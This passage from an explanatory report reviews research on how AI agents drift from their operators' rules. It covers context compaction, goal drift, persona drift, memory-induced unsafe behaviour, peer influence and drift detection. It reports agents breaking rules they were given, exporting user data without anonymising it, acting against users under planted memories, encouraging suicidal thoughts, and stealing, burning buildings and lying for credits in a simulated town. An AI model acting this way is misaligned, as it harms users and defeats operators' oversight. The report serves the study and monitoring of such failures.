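Compaction raised violations of the five company rules by 50 percentage points and of the four safety norms by 6. Models learn in training to refuse to hand over a social security number, so they need no reminder in the context. But an instruction to phone a supplier before paying into a new account exists only in the context, where compaction can remove it. Common safety tests mostly cover the trained norms, so an agent could pass them after compaction even if it had lost every rule its owner wrote.

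How often this happens in practice depends heavily on the harness. Chen's headline figure of 30% comes from a harsh test, in which the summaries were deliberately kept very short. When summaries could run to 300 words, 88% of them kept the rule and the models broke it in 7% of episodes. At 15 words, 23% kept it and the models broke it in 28% of episodes. But a long-running agent goes through many compactions, and in a test with four in a row, violations rose to 78%. Violations were also common with the summarising component of LangMem, a widely used memory library for agents. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

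The rule's position also matters. Many harnesses exempt the system message, the standing text at the start of the context, from compaction. Violations of rules placed there did not increase. They rose by 50 points for a standing instruction from the user, 45 for an entry in memory and 33 for a policy that arrived through a tool. Yue apparently gave her instruction in an ordinary message.

### Constraint pinning and its limits

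Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps a copy of the rules that the summariser cannot change. The harness holds this copy in a protected store, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. With pinning, violations returned to zero for all seven models. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the 10,000 or more tokens at which Chen expects production systems to compact their history. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original context.

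Pinning works only for rules that the harness can find and quote. If a bank's caution about one customer has to be inferred from six emails, none of which states a rule, the harness has nothing to pin. Changes to the rules are a harder problem, because the model cannot tell from the text alone whether the operator wrote a later message that claims to replace a pinned rule. In a stress test of this weakness, violations rose to 17%, and labelling the pinned rule as the operator's own reduced them only to 10%. Chen proposes a separate, trusted channel for the operator's instructions, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

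Pinning also guarantees only that the rule stays in the context, and the model can still break it. An action gate such as the £10,000 hold does not depend on the model following the rule, so it works whether or not the rule is in the context.

### Whether rules fade in a long conversation

Researchers noticed early on that chatbots stray from instructions that are still in their context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". They then went back to each round, replaced the original message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to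 follow the other chatbot's.

Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the cause. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights within each attention component add up to 1. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the total weight on the instruction stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote and dropped each time the other side spoke. They showed that attention to the instruction and compliance with it fall together, but they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

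The models in that experiment are now very old, and there is evidence against the idea that decay continues without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B. At each turn they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for behaviour that keeps to the goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_t, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. It did not keep rising. It moved up and down around a steady level, which they estimated by fitting

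D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the expected change is zero at D* = −a/b. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, for example, the divergence would settle around 20. The estimated D* for the smaller Llama model was 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7, and a separate model also graded the replies higher.

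This is good evidence that short conversations need not get steadily worse and that a simple reminder helps, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that runs for weeks. In one of the two test sets the conversations were only eight turns long, and in the other the models played customers, not agents. Random noise alone makes b negative, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one, so the fitted equation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the divergence probably arises because Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently at any point in a conversation. For a bank, the main difficulty is that D_t averages over all the words. An agent that stops telephoning suppliers may write almost the same text as before, so the average could stay level even though the agent has dropped the one rule that matters.

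### Intermediate goals and pressure

Agents can lose their goals in a similar way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as what happens when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. For example, a payment agent told to clear a backlog before checking the unusual invoices might keep clearing invoices quickly after the backlog is gone.

In *Technical Report*, an early study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set a lasting goal of low carbon emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a target. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the agents were at switching back to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly unaffected after 64 steps and more than 90,000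 tokens. Agents failed more often by keeping polluting shares they should have sold than by buying new ones.

The same study tested whether length alone caused the drift, as attention decay would suggest. When the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they restored the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift grew with the number of those replies. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, which fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that planted errors lead to new ones. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

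Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit, then sent them 30 steps of news and emails urging them to care about emissions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted.

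The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but did not fully act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered. In a harder version, where the agent also had to switch goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares, the same error of omission as in 2025.

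When a bank upgrades a model in the middle of a long session, the new model receives the record of the old model's habits and may continue them, even if it is a better model. Starting a new session with the original instructions and a checked list of unfinished work would avoid most of this. The test of takeovers under pressure started from a single drifted run, so the models might rank differently with another.

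In a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, agents had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions, and when they took over a record that already showed drift, all but Qwen3-235B recovered well in the basic version of the test. Following these instructions meant making critically ill patients without insurance wait. A low drift score shows only that an agent follows its instructions, which may themselves be bad.

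The ranking was different for coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a rule in the system prompt and comments in the code giving reasons to break it. In one case, involving payment software, the rule was to skip a repeated login check for speed, and the comments cited security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke that rule, but it broke the rules in other cases, including one where the rule was to write passwords into the code.

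GPT-5 mini drifted here despite being among the steadiest models in the trading simulation, so a good result on one test of goal drift is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another kind of work. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which their developers had presumably trained them to value. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments praised the usefulness of full data, and exported user records without anonymising them. Each new task added both arguments and text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from that of length. The rule stayed in the system prompt throughout, so pinning it would not have helped.

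### Drift in an assigned persona

The subject of a conversation can also change how a model behaves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. Subtracting a model's average activations in the roles from its average in its normal manner gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its usual helpful persona.

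They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near their usual position when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy or probed the model's own nature. A model that had moved away from its usual persona was more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn (the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52). In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama moved further away with each exchange and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

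Much of this movement seems to be a reaction to the current message. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model that drifts in an emotional conversation may therefore drift back when the subject changes, although its earlier replies also influence what the user writes next. On this evidence, persona drift poses little risk in a payment agent that reads invoices, but more in a chatbot that a hospital offers to patients.

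Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold the persona in place, which they call activation capping. Let h be the activations at one layer of the model, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. If the position is 7 and τ is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It requires access to the activations, so a bank or hospital that rents a model through an API cannot do this itself.

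### Drift through memory and self-modification

Restarting an agent clears its context but leaves its stored memories. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a standard test. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed. The baseline agent had no added text, so part of the effect could come from adding any long block of programming advice.

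An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from successes stored in its memory. In a simulation of 100 customer-service cases, an agent stored each case with the customer's rating, and researchers tested it on the same ten queries after every ten cases. Its behaviour was stable until the test at case 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The simulation was small, so case 60 is not a general threshold, but the change was abrupt enough that a review at case 50 would have approved the agent.

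The main test of this effect used 40 sets of memories that the researchers wrote by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. With these memories, seven leading models of the time acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when they had no memories. The researchers wrote the memories to reward bad shortcuts, so the figure shows how easily such memories sway a model, not how often they would build up in a real bank. Telling the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%. The same advice raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

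Some agents also rewrite their own software. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of tasks in which a tool made for a harmless first task might be unsafe in the second, and the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another experiment, an automatic optimiser redesigned an agent's workflow to score better on programming problems. The new workflow wrote three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Agents that retrained their own weights also became less safe, but gradually, without the sudden jump seen with memories.

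When a memory changes an agent's behaviour, someone has to find out which one. The agent may retrieve several memories for each action, and the most suspicious-looking one may not be the cause. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a booking agent with five retrieved memories. The agent got a false payment address from a memory that looked routine, and the oddest of the five was harmless.

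Their method changes one memory at a time:

1. Restore the agent to its saved state just before an action.
2. Let it continue with all its memories as they were.
3. Return to the same state, rewrite one memory to remove the suspect instruction while keeping its ordinary facts, and let the agent continue again under the same conditions.
4. Compare the two runs. Did the next action change, did an attack or a rule violation disappear, and did the agent now complete its task?
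5. Repeat the comparison, take a majority vote on each of these outcomes, and move on to the next memory.

If only the memory has changed between the runs, the memory explains the difference. But testing every memory this way takes a lot of computation. An agent that retrieves five memories for each of 20 actions needs 100 extra replays, even if each is run only once. DriftGuard therefore does the replays in advance and uses the results to train a small model, which estimates each memory's risk from information available before the agent acts. During live use, DriftGuard flags any memory whose estimated risk passes a threshold and neutralises it before the action. Pan and colleagues report that this identifies the responsible memories accurately and is fast enough for live use.

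The design works better against a single bad memory than against a habit built from many. If 20 stored cases all link refunds to high ratings, neutralising one leaves 19, and the agent still grants the refund. Because the two runs look the same each time, no single memory appears to be the cause. The bank would have to test the cases as a group or restore a copy of the memory from before the habit formed.

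## How groups of agents change one another's behaviour

An agent's context can also contain material from other agents. The bank's payment agent might read notes left by a fraud-checking agent, receive messages from a supplier's invoicing agent, and compete with both for time with the staff who approve unusual payments. Any of these can alter what the payment agent does, even if nobody has changed its model, harness or own memory.

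Suppose the fraud-checking agent can mark an invoice "supplier verified". The payment agent telephones the supplier for 99% of unmarked invoices but for only 10% of marked ones. In March, 2% of invoices carry the mark. In June, after an update to the fraud-checking agent, 60% do. The payment agent's rate of phone calls then falls from 97% to 46%. More generally, let m be whatever other agents have contributed to a task. Then

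B_t(a|x) = Σ_m Q_t(m|x) · R(a|x, m)

where Q_t(m|x) is how often the other agents contribute m to task x, and R(a|x, m) is the probability that the payment agent responds with action a. A test of the payment agent alone fixes m, usually at nothing or at a few messages the testers wrote. It measures R for those messages and gives no information about Q_t.

The fall in calls is behavioural drift if the bank approved the two agents as one system, because B_t has then changed. If the marks come from a supplier's agent, they are part of the input, and the change is data shift.

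### How easily one model sways another

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured R directly for pairs of models. Seven open-weight models judged short texts, deciding whether a statement was positive, a common-sense claim was true, or a remark was sarcastic. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and judged the text again. The researchers ran each step ten times per text to measure how far the probability of an answer moved, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift). Most pairs scored above 0.5.

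Models that were consistent on their own were no harder to influence. Gemma 27B gave the same sarcasm label in all ten runs for about 98% of the texts, yet its average shift after another model disagreed was 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B gave varying labels on 58% of the texts and had the smallest shift, 0.28. So a bank that runs the same invoices through its payment agent ten times and gets the same answers still knows little about how the agent will respond when another agent disagrees. Testing the agent against a copy of itself would not reliably show this either. GPT-OSS shifted 17% to 79% less in response to other models than to a copy of itself, while Llama 70B shifted 13% to 27% more.

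These models are fairly old, and detecting sarcasm in a short text is close to guesswork, so a model has little basis for keeping its answer. A model that changes its answer can also be correcting a mistake.

Laustsen and colleagues found no reliable advantage for larger models when the two models differed. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) suggests that larger models do have an advantage. Its experiments mix equal numbers of agents running different models, such as Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and fill each agent's memory with a label assigned to its model. In the trials the paper illustrates, the whole group ends up using the largest model's label. But no label in this game is more correct than another, so the result may not apply to a dispute about an invoice.

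In larger groups, small early differences can grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment on how people choose music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, agents in one population chose independently, while agents in 16 separate populations of 720 saw how many recommendations every song already had. In eight of those 16, the most popular songs also came first in the list.

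When agents chose independently, two halves of the same population gave almost identical results. When agents saw the counts, different songs became hits in different populations, even though the model, songs and instructions were the same. For all 13 models, in the populations with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. In 15 of 16 groups in the original experiment with people, later choices moved back towards the songs that independent listeners preferred. The AI populations showed no consistent movement like this.

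More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level in the ranked condition. Comparing agents with people is much less reliable than comparing populations of agents, because the people listened to recordings and the agents read lyrics. The comparison between populations matters for testing. If eight branches of a bank run identical agents that can see which suppliers earlier agents trusted, the branches may end up trusting different suppliers. A trial in one branch would then not reliably predict how agents behave in the other seven.

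### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the best-known long experiment on groups of agents, put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The simulation had over 40 locations, live news and weather, and more than 120 tools. Agents could send messages, write diaries, research, vote, pay one another, steal, punch and set fire to buildings. Each had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and a supply of energy that ran down constantly. An agent whose energy reached zero died. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by persuading the others that their work deserved a grant. Agents could also propose laws, which passed with 70% support.

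The researchers ran five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four, a single model ran all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. The crime counts below cover successful punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
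| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour; 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate voting with real dissent; 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | A few proposals before the collapse; no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | Proposals but no votes; no new articles |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Heavy participation, with approval near deadlock; 15 new articles |

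The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but did not take the actions they needed to survive. A low crime count is therefore weak evidence that a group of agents works well.

### What contact between models changed

Emergence AI's account draws a striking lesson from the mixed world. Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves turned to intimidation and theft, from which the company concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The paper's own figures give little support to this. They show the share of each model's actions that broke the rules:

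| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, on day 10. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the shared library. Kade retaliated by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. The figures show no sign that this behaviour spread, as the other Claude agent committed no violations.

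Such episodes are also too rare to compare between the mixed world and the Claude-only world. Kade had one in 4,122 actions in the mixed world, while the Kade in the Claude-only world took only 1,826 actions. If the rate were the same in both worlds, the Claude-only Kade would have no episodes about 64% of the time.

Grok's behaviour changed far more, and in the other direction. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved agents around them restrained the Grok agents, but differences in their roles may also have contributed. The conflict mediator's role description recommends "physical confrontations", and the resource strategist's suggests destabilising rivals. In the Grok-only world, Grok ran both of these agents, and both were involved in the first day's fights and thefts. In the mixed world, Gemini ran them, while Grok ran a scientist, an intelligence specialist and a designer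 of new capabilities. Role alone does not determine behaviour, since the Gemini mediator had only three recorded violations, but a fair comparison would give Grok the same three roles in both worlds. The Grok-only world also had chains of retaliation, with one punch leading to another within a minute, which require two agents willing to fight.

In the mixed world, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, accounted for 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's table. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The company's website lists 352 crimes for the mixed world, and the paper reports 28 acts of arson by Flora in one place and 56 in another.

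### Deception in the world with no crimes

The Claude-only world had no recorded crimes but the most verified lies. Agents asked others for help, claiming that they had no credits left and were about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages by having a language model flag suspicious actions and then checking each flag against the ledger and other logs. The same check confirmed 12 deceptions of all kinds in the mixed world, five in the Gemini world and four in the Grok world.

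The check removed many false flags, including complaints about real thefts that the language model had wrongly flagged as false. But it counts one false plea sent to five agents five times, so a few incidents can look like many. The Claude world's 29 flags came from about six episodes, and 11 of them came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. The paper lists deception among the forbidden acts, but the prompts and founding constitution it prints forbid only violence, theft and arson.

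None of the 12 verified deceptions in the mixed world came from a Claude agent. If contact with other models had corrupted the Claude agents, we would expect them to lie more there. But the mixed world had only two Claude agents, so this is weak evidence about any effect.

### Whether the agents drifted

In the Grok world, agents were fighting within hours of the start, and five of the ten had broken the rules by the end of the first day. This does not fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct traits.

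The Gemini world does not look like drift either. The total number of crimes there rose in a nearly straight line, as it would at a constant rate, such as that of the payment agent with the same small chance of a fault on every action. The simplest reading is that Gemini 3 Flash had a steady tendency to break these rules from the first day, and that a shorter test in the same town would have exposed it.

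One complication is that the language model checking for violations flagged about 37 a day in the Gemini world over the first eight days and about 80 a day over the last nine. Those flags include failed attempts and mentions of past crimes, and there are more past crimes to mention as time goes on. Counting successful crimes per action for each day would show whether the crime rate rose.

The mixed world's total number of violations rose steeply and then levelled off. According to the company's website, seven of the ten agents had died. This is a simpler explanation than Akkil and colleagues' suggestions that the violations had reached saturation or that the group had begun to restrain itself.

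Kade's case resembles the date-format fault that appears only when the first American invoice arrives. Nobody burned down a house in the Claude-only world, so it doesn't show how a Claude agent responds to arson. Burning down the home of a newly started Kade would test this. If the new Kade also steals from the arsonist, the response was there from the beginning, but if only the Kade with ten days of memories does so, its behaviour has drifted.

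The lying in the Claude-only world may be the best candidate for drift. There were no flags for lying for nine days, then 29 in the next eight. Even here, the agents may simply have run short of credits in the second week, a situation they had not met before. With about six episodes, it is hard to tell whether the cause was drift or the new situation.

Akkil and colleagues are open about several limits. They ran each world several times and found the same broad outcomes, but the numbers varied, and the published figures come from one run per world. They used low-cost models, and flagship models may behave differently. The town also offers limited evidence about how agents would behave in a bank. Every agent's prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, while noting that violence is criminal, and the description of the arson tool recommends it only for characters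 bent on "destruction, revenge, or chaos". The researchers work for Emergence AI, which Tech Monitor describes as a builder of agent systems for businesses, and they use the results to argue for limits enforced in software, though to their credit they published the figures that undercut their company's headline.

### The projected 42% fall in *Agent Drift*

A claim that groups of agents lose 42% of their task success over time comes from *Agent Drift*, by Abhishek Rath, an independent researcher. Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 parts, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

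| Group | Weight | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.30 | Similar answers to similar inputs; similar reasoning steps; confidence that matches accuracy |
| Tools | 0.25 | Which tools the agents use; in what order; with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new types of error; how often people have to step in |

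The index averages the three parts in each group and adds up the weighted averages. It compares behaviour in each window of 50 interactions with behaviour in the first 20, and signals drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The index is a useful checklist of things to log, but it has a serious weakness as an alarm because an average can hide a complete failure. If all three tool scores fell to zero and every other score stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. If the payment agent stopped telephoning suppliers and this halved one tool score, the index would fall only from 1 to about 0.96. The index would also fall if an agent adapted properly to a new sanctions law.

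The 42% figure is the relative fall in task success, from 87.3% in workflows with a high index to 50.6% in workflows with a low one, a difference of 36.7 percentage points. These numbers, like the paper's other results, come from simulated workflows, not working agents. Rath gave the simulated agents the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models and generated the correct answers synthetically, so the size of the fall depends on what Rath built into the simulation. Rath calls the results projected but also refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the figures for field data.

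Another result is partly circular. The paper reports that people had to step in about three times as often in drifting workflows, but how often people step in is one of the 12 factors that determine which workflows count as drifting.

A fall this large would be cheap to measure in a real system. About 30 independent tasks early in a deployment and 30 comparable ones later would detect a drop from 87% to 51% at least four times in five. A sound measurement would need:

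- real agents, with a dated record of every change to their models, harnesses and memories;
- the same set of tasks at each date, with outcomes scored by software or by people who do not know the date;
- a comparison group that starts from the same state but is restarted regularly or cut off from the other agents, to separate the effects of time and contact;
- several parallel groups, since Hashemi and colleagues found that identical populations can go different ways.

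Anyone who wants to use an index as an alarm would also have to plant known faults and measure how many it detects, how long it takes to detect them, and how many false alarms it raises.

### Evidence from live systems

There is very little field evidence on how agents influence one another, and almost none from agents that do a company's work together. The main public source is Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed its posts at a time when it had more than two million registered agents. The agents interacted a great deal but influenced one another very little. Individual agents barely adjusted what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with, no lasting leaders emerged, and the posts did not become more alike.

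*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found more influence between agents. Agents posted more after one of their posts attracted many upvotes, and their later posts moved further from the persona they had declared. Threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies, although agents usually dropped out of a quarrel before it escalated. The two studies' findings can both be true, since an agent's tone may change in one thread while the average meaning of its posts hardly changes. Neither study could assign agents to conversations at random, so an inflammatory subject could have produced both the hostile early posts and the hostile replies, without one influencing the other.

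Moltbook agents chat on a social network, which is very different from work such as paying invoices. They have no shared task, so the data cannot show whether contact with other agents makes them worse at their work.

Better tools for studying working systems are at an early stage. Hafez and colleagues propose measuring how much each message reduces uncertainty about the next one, which requires only the messages. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the measure fell by around 90%, so it does depend on whether a reply fits what came before. But their data included only eight conversations between language models, each 25 turns long, and none contained a known fault.

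A bank that already runs several agents could learn more from its own logs by running the payment agent twice on the same invoices, first with notes like those the other agents wrote in March and then with notes like those they write in June. If the payment agent makes fewer phone calls in the second run, the change in the notes caused the drop.

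## How drift is detected, and how late

A bank can look for drift in the tasks that reach its payment agent (P_t(x) in the earlier definition), in what the agent does with them (B_t(a|x)), and in how the payments turn out, which determines the average cost (L_t).

Outcomes matter most because they include the damage the bank wants to avoid, but they arrive last. The bank sees an invoice at once and can log the payment seconds later, but it may not learn that the money went to a fraudster until the real supplier asks six weeks later why it hasn't been paid. Some outcomes never reach the bank, for instance when the agent refuses a legitimate payment and the customer moves to another bank without saying why. Inputs and behaviour give earlier but indirect evidence.

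### Watching the inputs

Lenders commonly watch their inputs with the population stability index. It sorts cases into groups and compares each group's current share, p_i, with its share in a reference period, q_i:

PSI = Σ_i (p_i − q_i) · ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose companies and sole traders each sent half of last year's invoices, and the split is now 60/40. Then

PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

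The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different groups cannot cancel out.

A common rule of thumb, repeated in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), treats an index below 0.1 as no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, puts the upper limit at 0.2. Fixed limits like these ignore sample size. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of groups and n and m are the sample sizes. With ten groups and 100 invoices in each sample, that average is 0.18. With 10,000 invoices in each, it is about 0.002, so even 0.04 would be a clear sign of change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the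 index, so that a bank can use a statistical test instead of a fixed limit.

Small groups can dominate the index. A group that grows from 0.1% of invoices to 2% adds 0.057, more than the entire shift from 50/50 to 60/40 does. If a group was empty in the reference period and now has one invoice, the index is infinite.

The index measures changes in an agent's inputs, so it can rise without any harm and stay flat when there is harm. When foreign invoices grew from 5% to 30% of the payment agent's work, the index would have reached 0.52, and the agent's error rate more than tripled. If the agent had been equally good at foreign and domestic invoices, the index would still have reached 0.52, but the change would have caused no losses. If a new sanctions rule makes some payments unlawful, or a software update stops the agent from telephoning suppliers, the index doesn't move because the mix of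 invoices is the same. It therefore makes sense to retest the agent on the new mix when the index is high, but a low index is weak evidence that the agent is working.

### Counting errors with a cumulative sum

Once the bank knows which payments were wrong, it can track the error rate directly. Comparing monthly averages can miss a bad week at the end of a good month. The cumulative sum test, which comes from industrial quality control, keeps a running score instead.

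The bank chooses a normal error rate, say 2%, and a bad rate that it wants to catch, say 4%. Every checked payment then changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the bad rate:

- a wrong payment adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693;
- a correct payment subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. The score cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a long period with few errors could push it so low that later errors would take longer to set off the alarm.

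At an error rate of 2%, the score tends to fall by 0.0063 per payment, so it stays near zero. At 4% it tends to rise by 0.0079. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 checked payments between false alarms, and the rise to 4% then takes roughly

9.21 / 0.00793 ≈ 1,160 checked payments

to detect. About 46 of those payments will be wrong, compared with 23 at the old rate.

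Accepting more false alarms does not speed up detection much. Lowering the threshold to ln(1,000) cuts that guarantee tenfold, but detection still takes about 870 payments. The size of the change affects the delay far more. With the original threshold, a jump to 10% sets off the alarm after about 180 payments, while a rise to 2.5% will probably go unnoticed for a very long time, because the score tends to fall at any error rate below 2.9%. A bank that wants to detect small rises has to design the test for them and accept a longer delay.

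### How late the alarm comes

The count of 1,160 covers only labelled payments, those with a record of whether they were right. Suppose the agent handles 500 payments a day and the bank normally learns of a mistake after 45 days, when somebody complains. The bank could also have staff check a random sample on the day of payment.

| Source of labels | Days to collect 1,160 | Days until alarm | Extra wrong payments by then |
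|---|---|---|---|
| All payments, after 45 days | 2 | 47 | 470 |
| A random 5%, after 45 days | 46 | 91 | 910 |
| A random 5%, checked the same day | 46 | 46 | 460 |
| A random 10%, checked the same day | 23 | 23 | 230 |

Checking one payment in 20 promptly therefore detects drift about as fast as learning the outcome of every payment six weeks late. It is also more reliable, because complaints are a biased sample. A supplier who wasn't paid will write to the bank, but one who was paid twice may not. Participants in the workshops for the report by Rao and colleagues saw the same problem with pop-up surveys, which most users ignore and unhappy ones answer.

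A random sample can still miss a fault in a small part of the work. In the earlier example, an updated model's errors on refunds rose from 2% to 10% while its overall error rate fell. A test on all requests would never detect that rise, and a separate test on refunds needs about 180 of them. If refunds are 5% of 500 requests a day, a daily random sample of 25 requests contains one or two refunds, and detection takes nearly five months. If staff check the same number of requests but choose all 25 of the day's refunds, detection takes about a week, but they learn nothing about the other 475 requests.

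### Repeating the same test prompts

A bank can test the model's behaviour directly instead of waiting for outcomes. It sends the model the same prompts at regular intervals and compares the answers. Any difference beyond random variation comes from a change in the system.

The cheapest kind of drift test, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the single letter "x" as a prompt, requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary from call to call even when the model is unchanged, partly because of other customers' requests in the same batch. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over, say, ten calls at each of two dates, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To test whether that difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the 20 results between the dates many times and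 counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. They had trained some versions on a little extra data, deleted some of the weights in others, and added noise to the rest. They scored this method and two older ones by the probability that an altered model gets a higher reading than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

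| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

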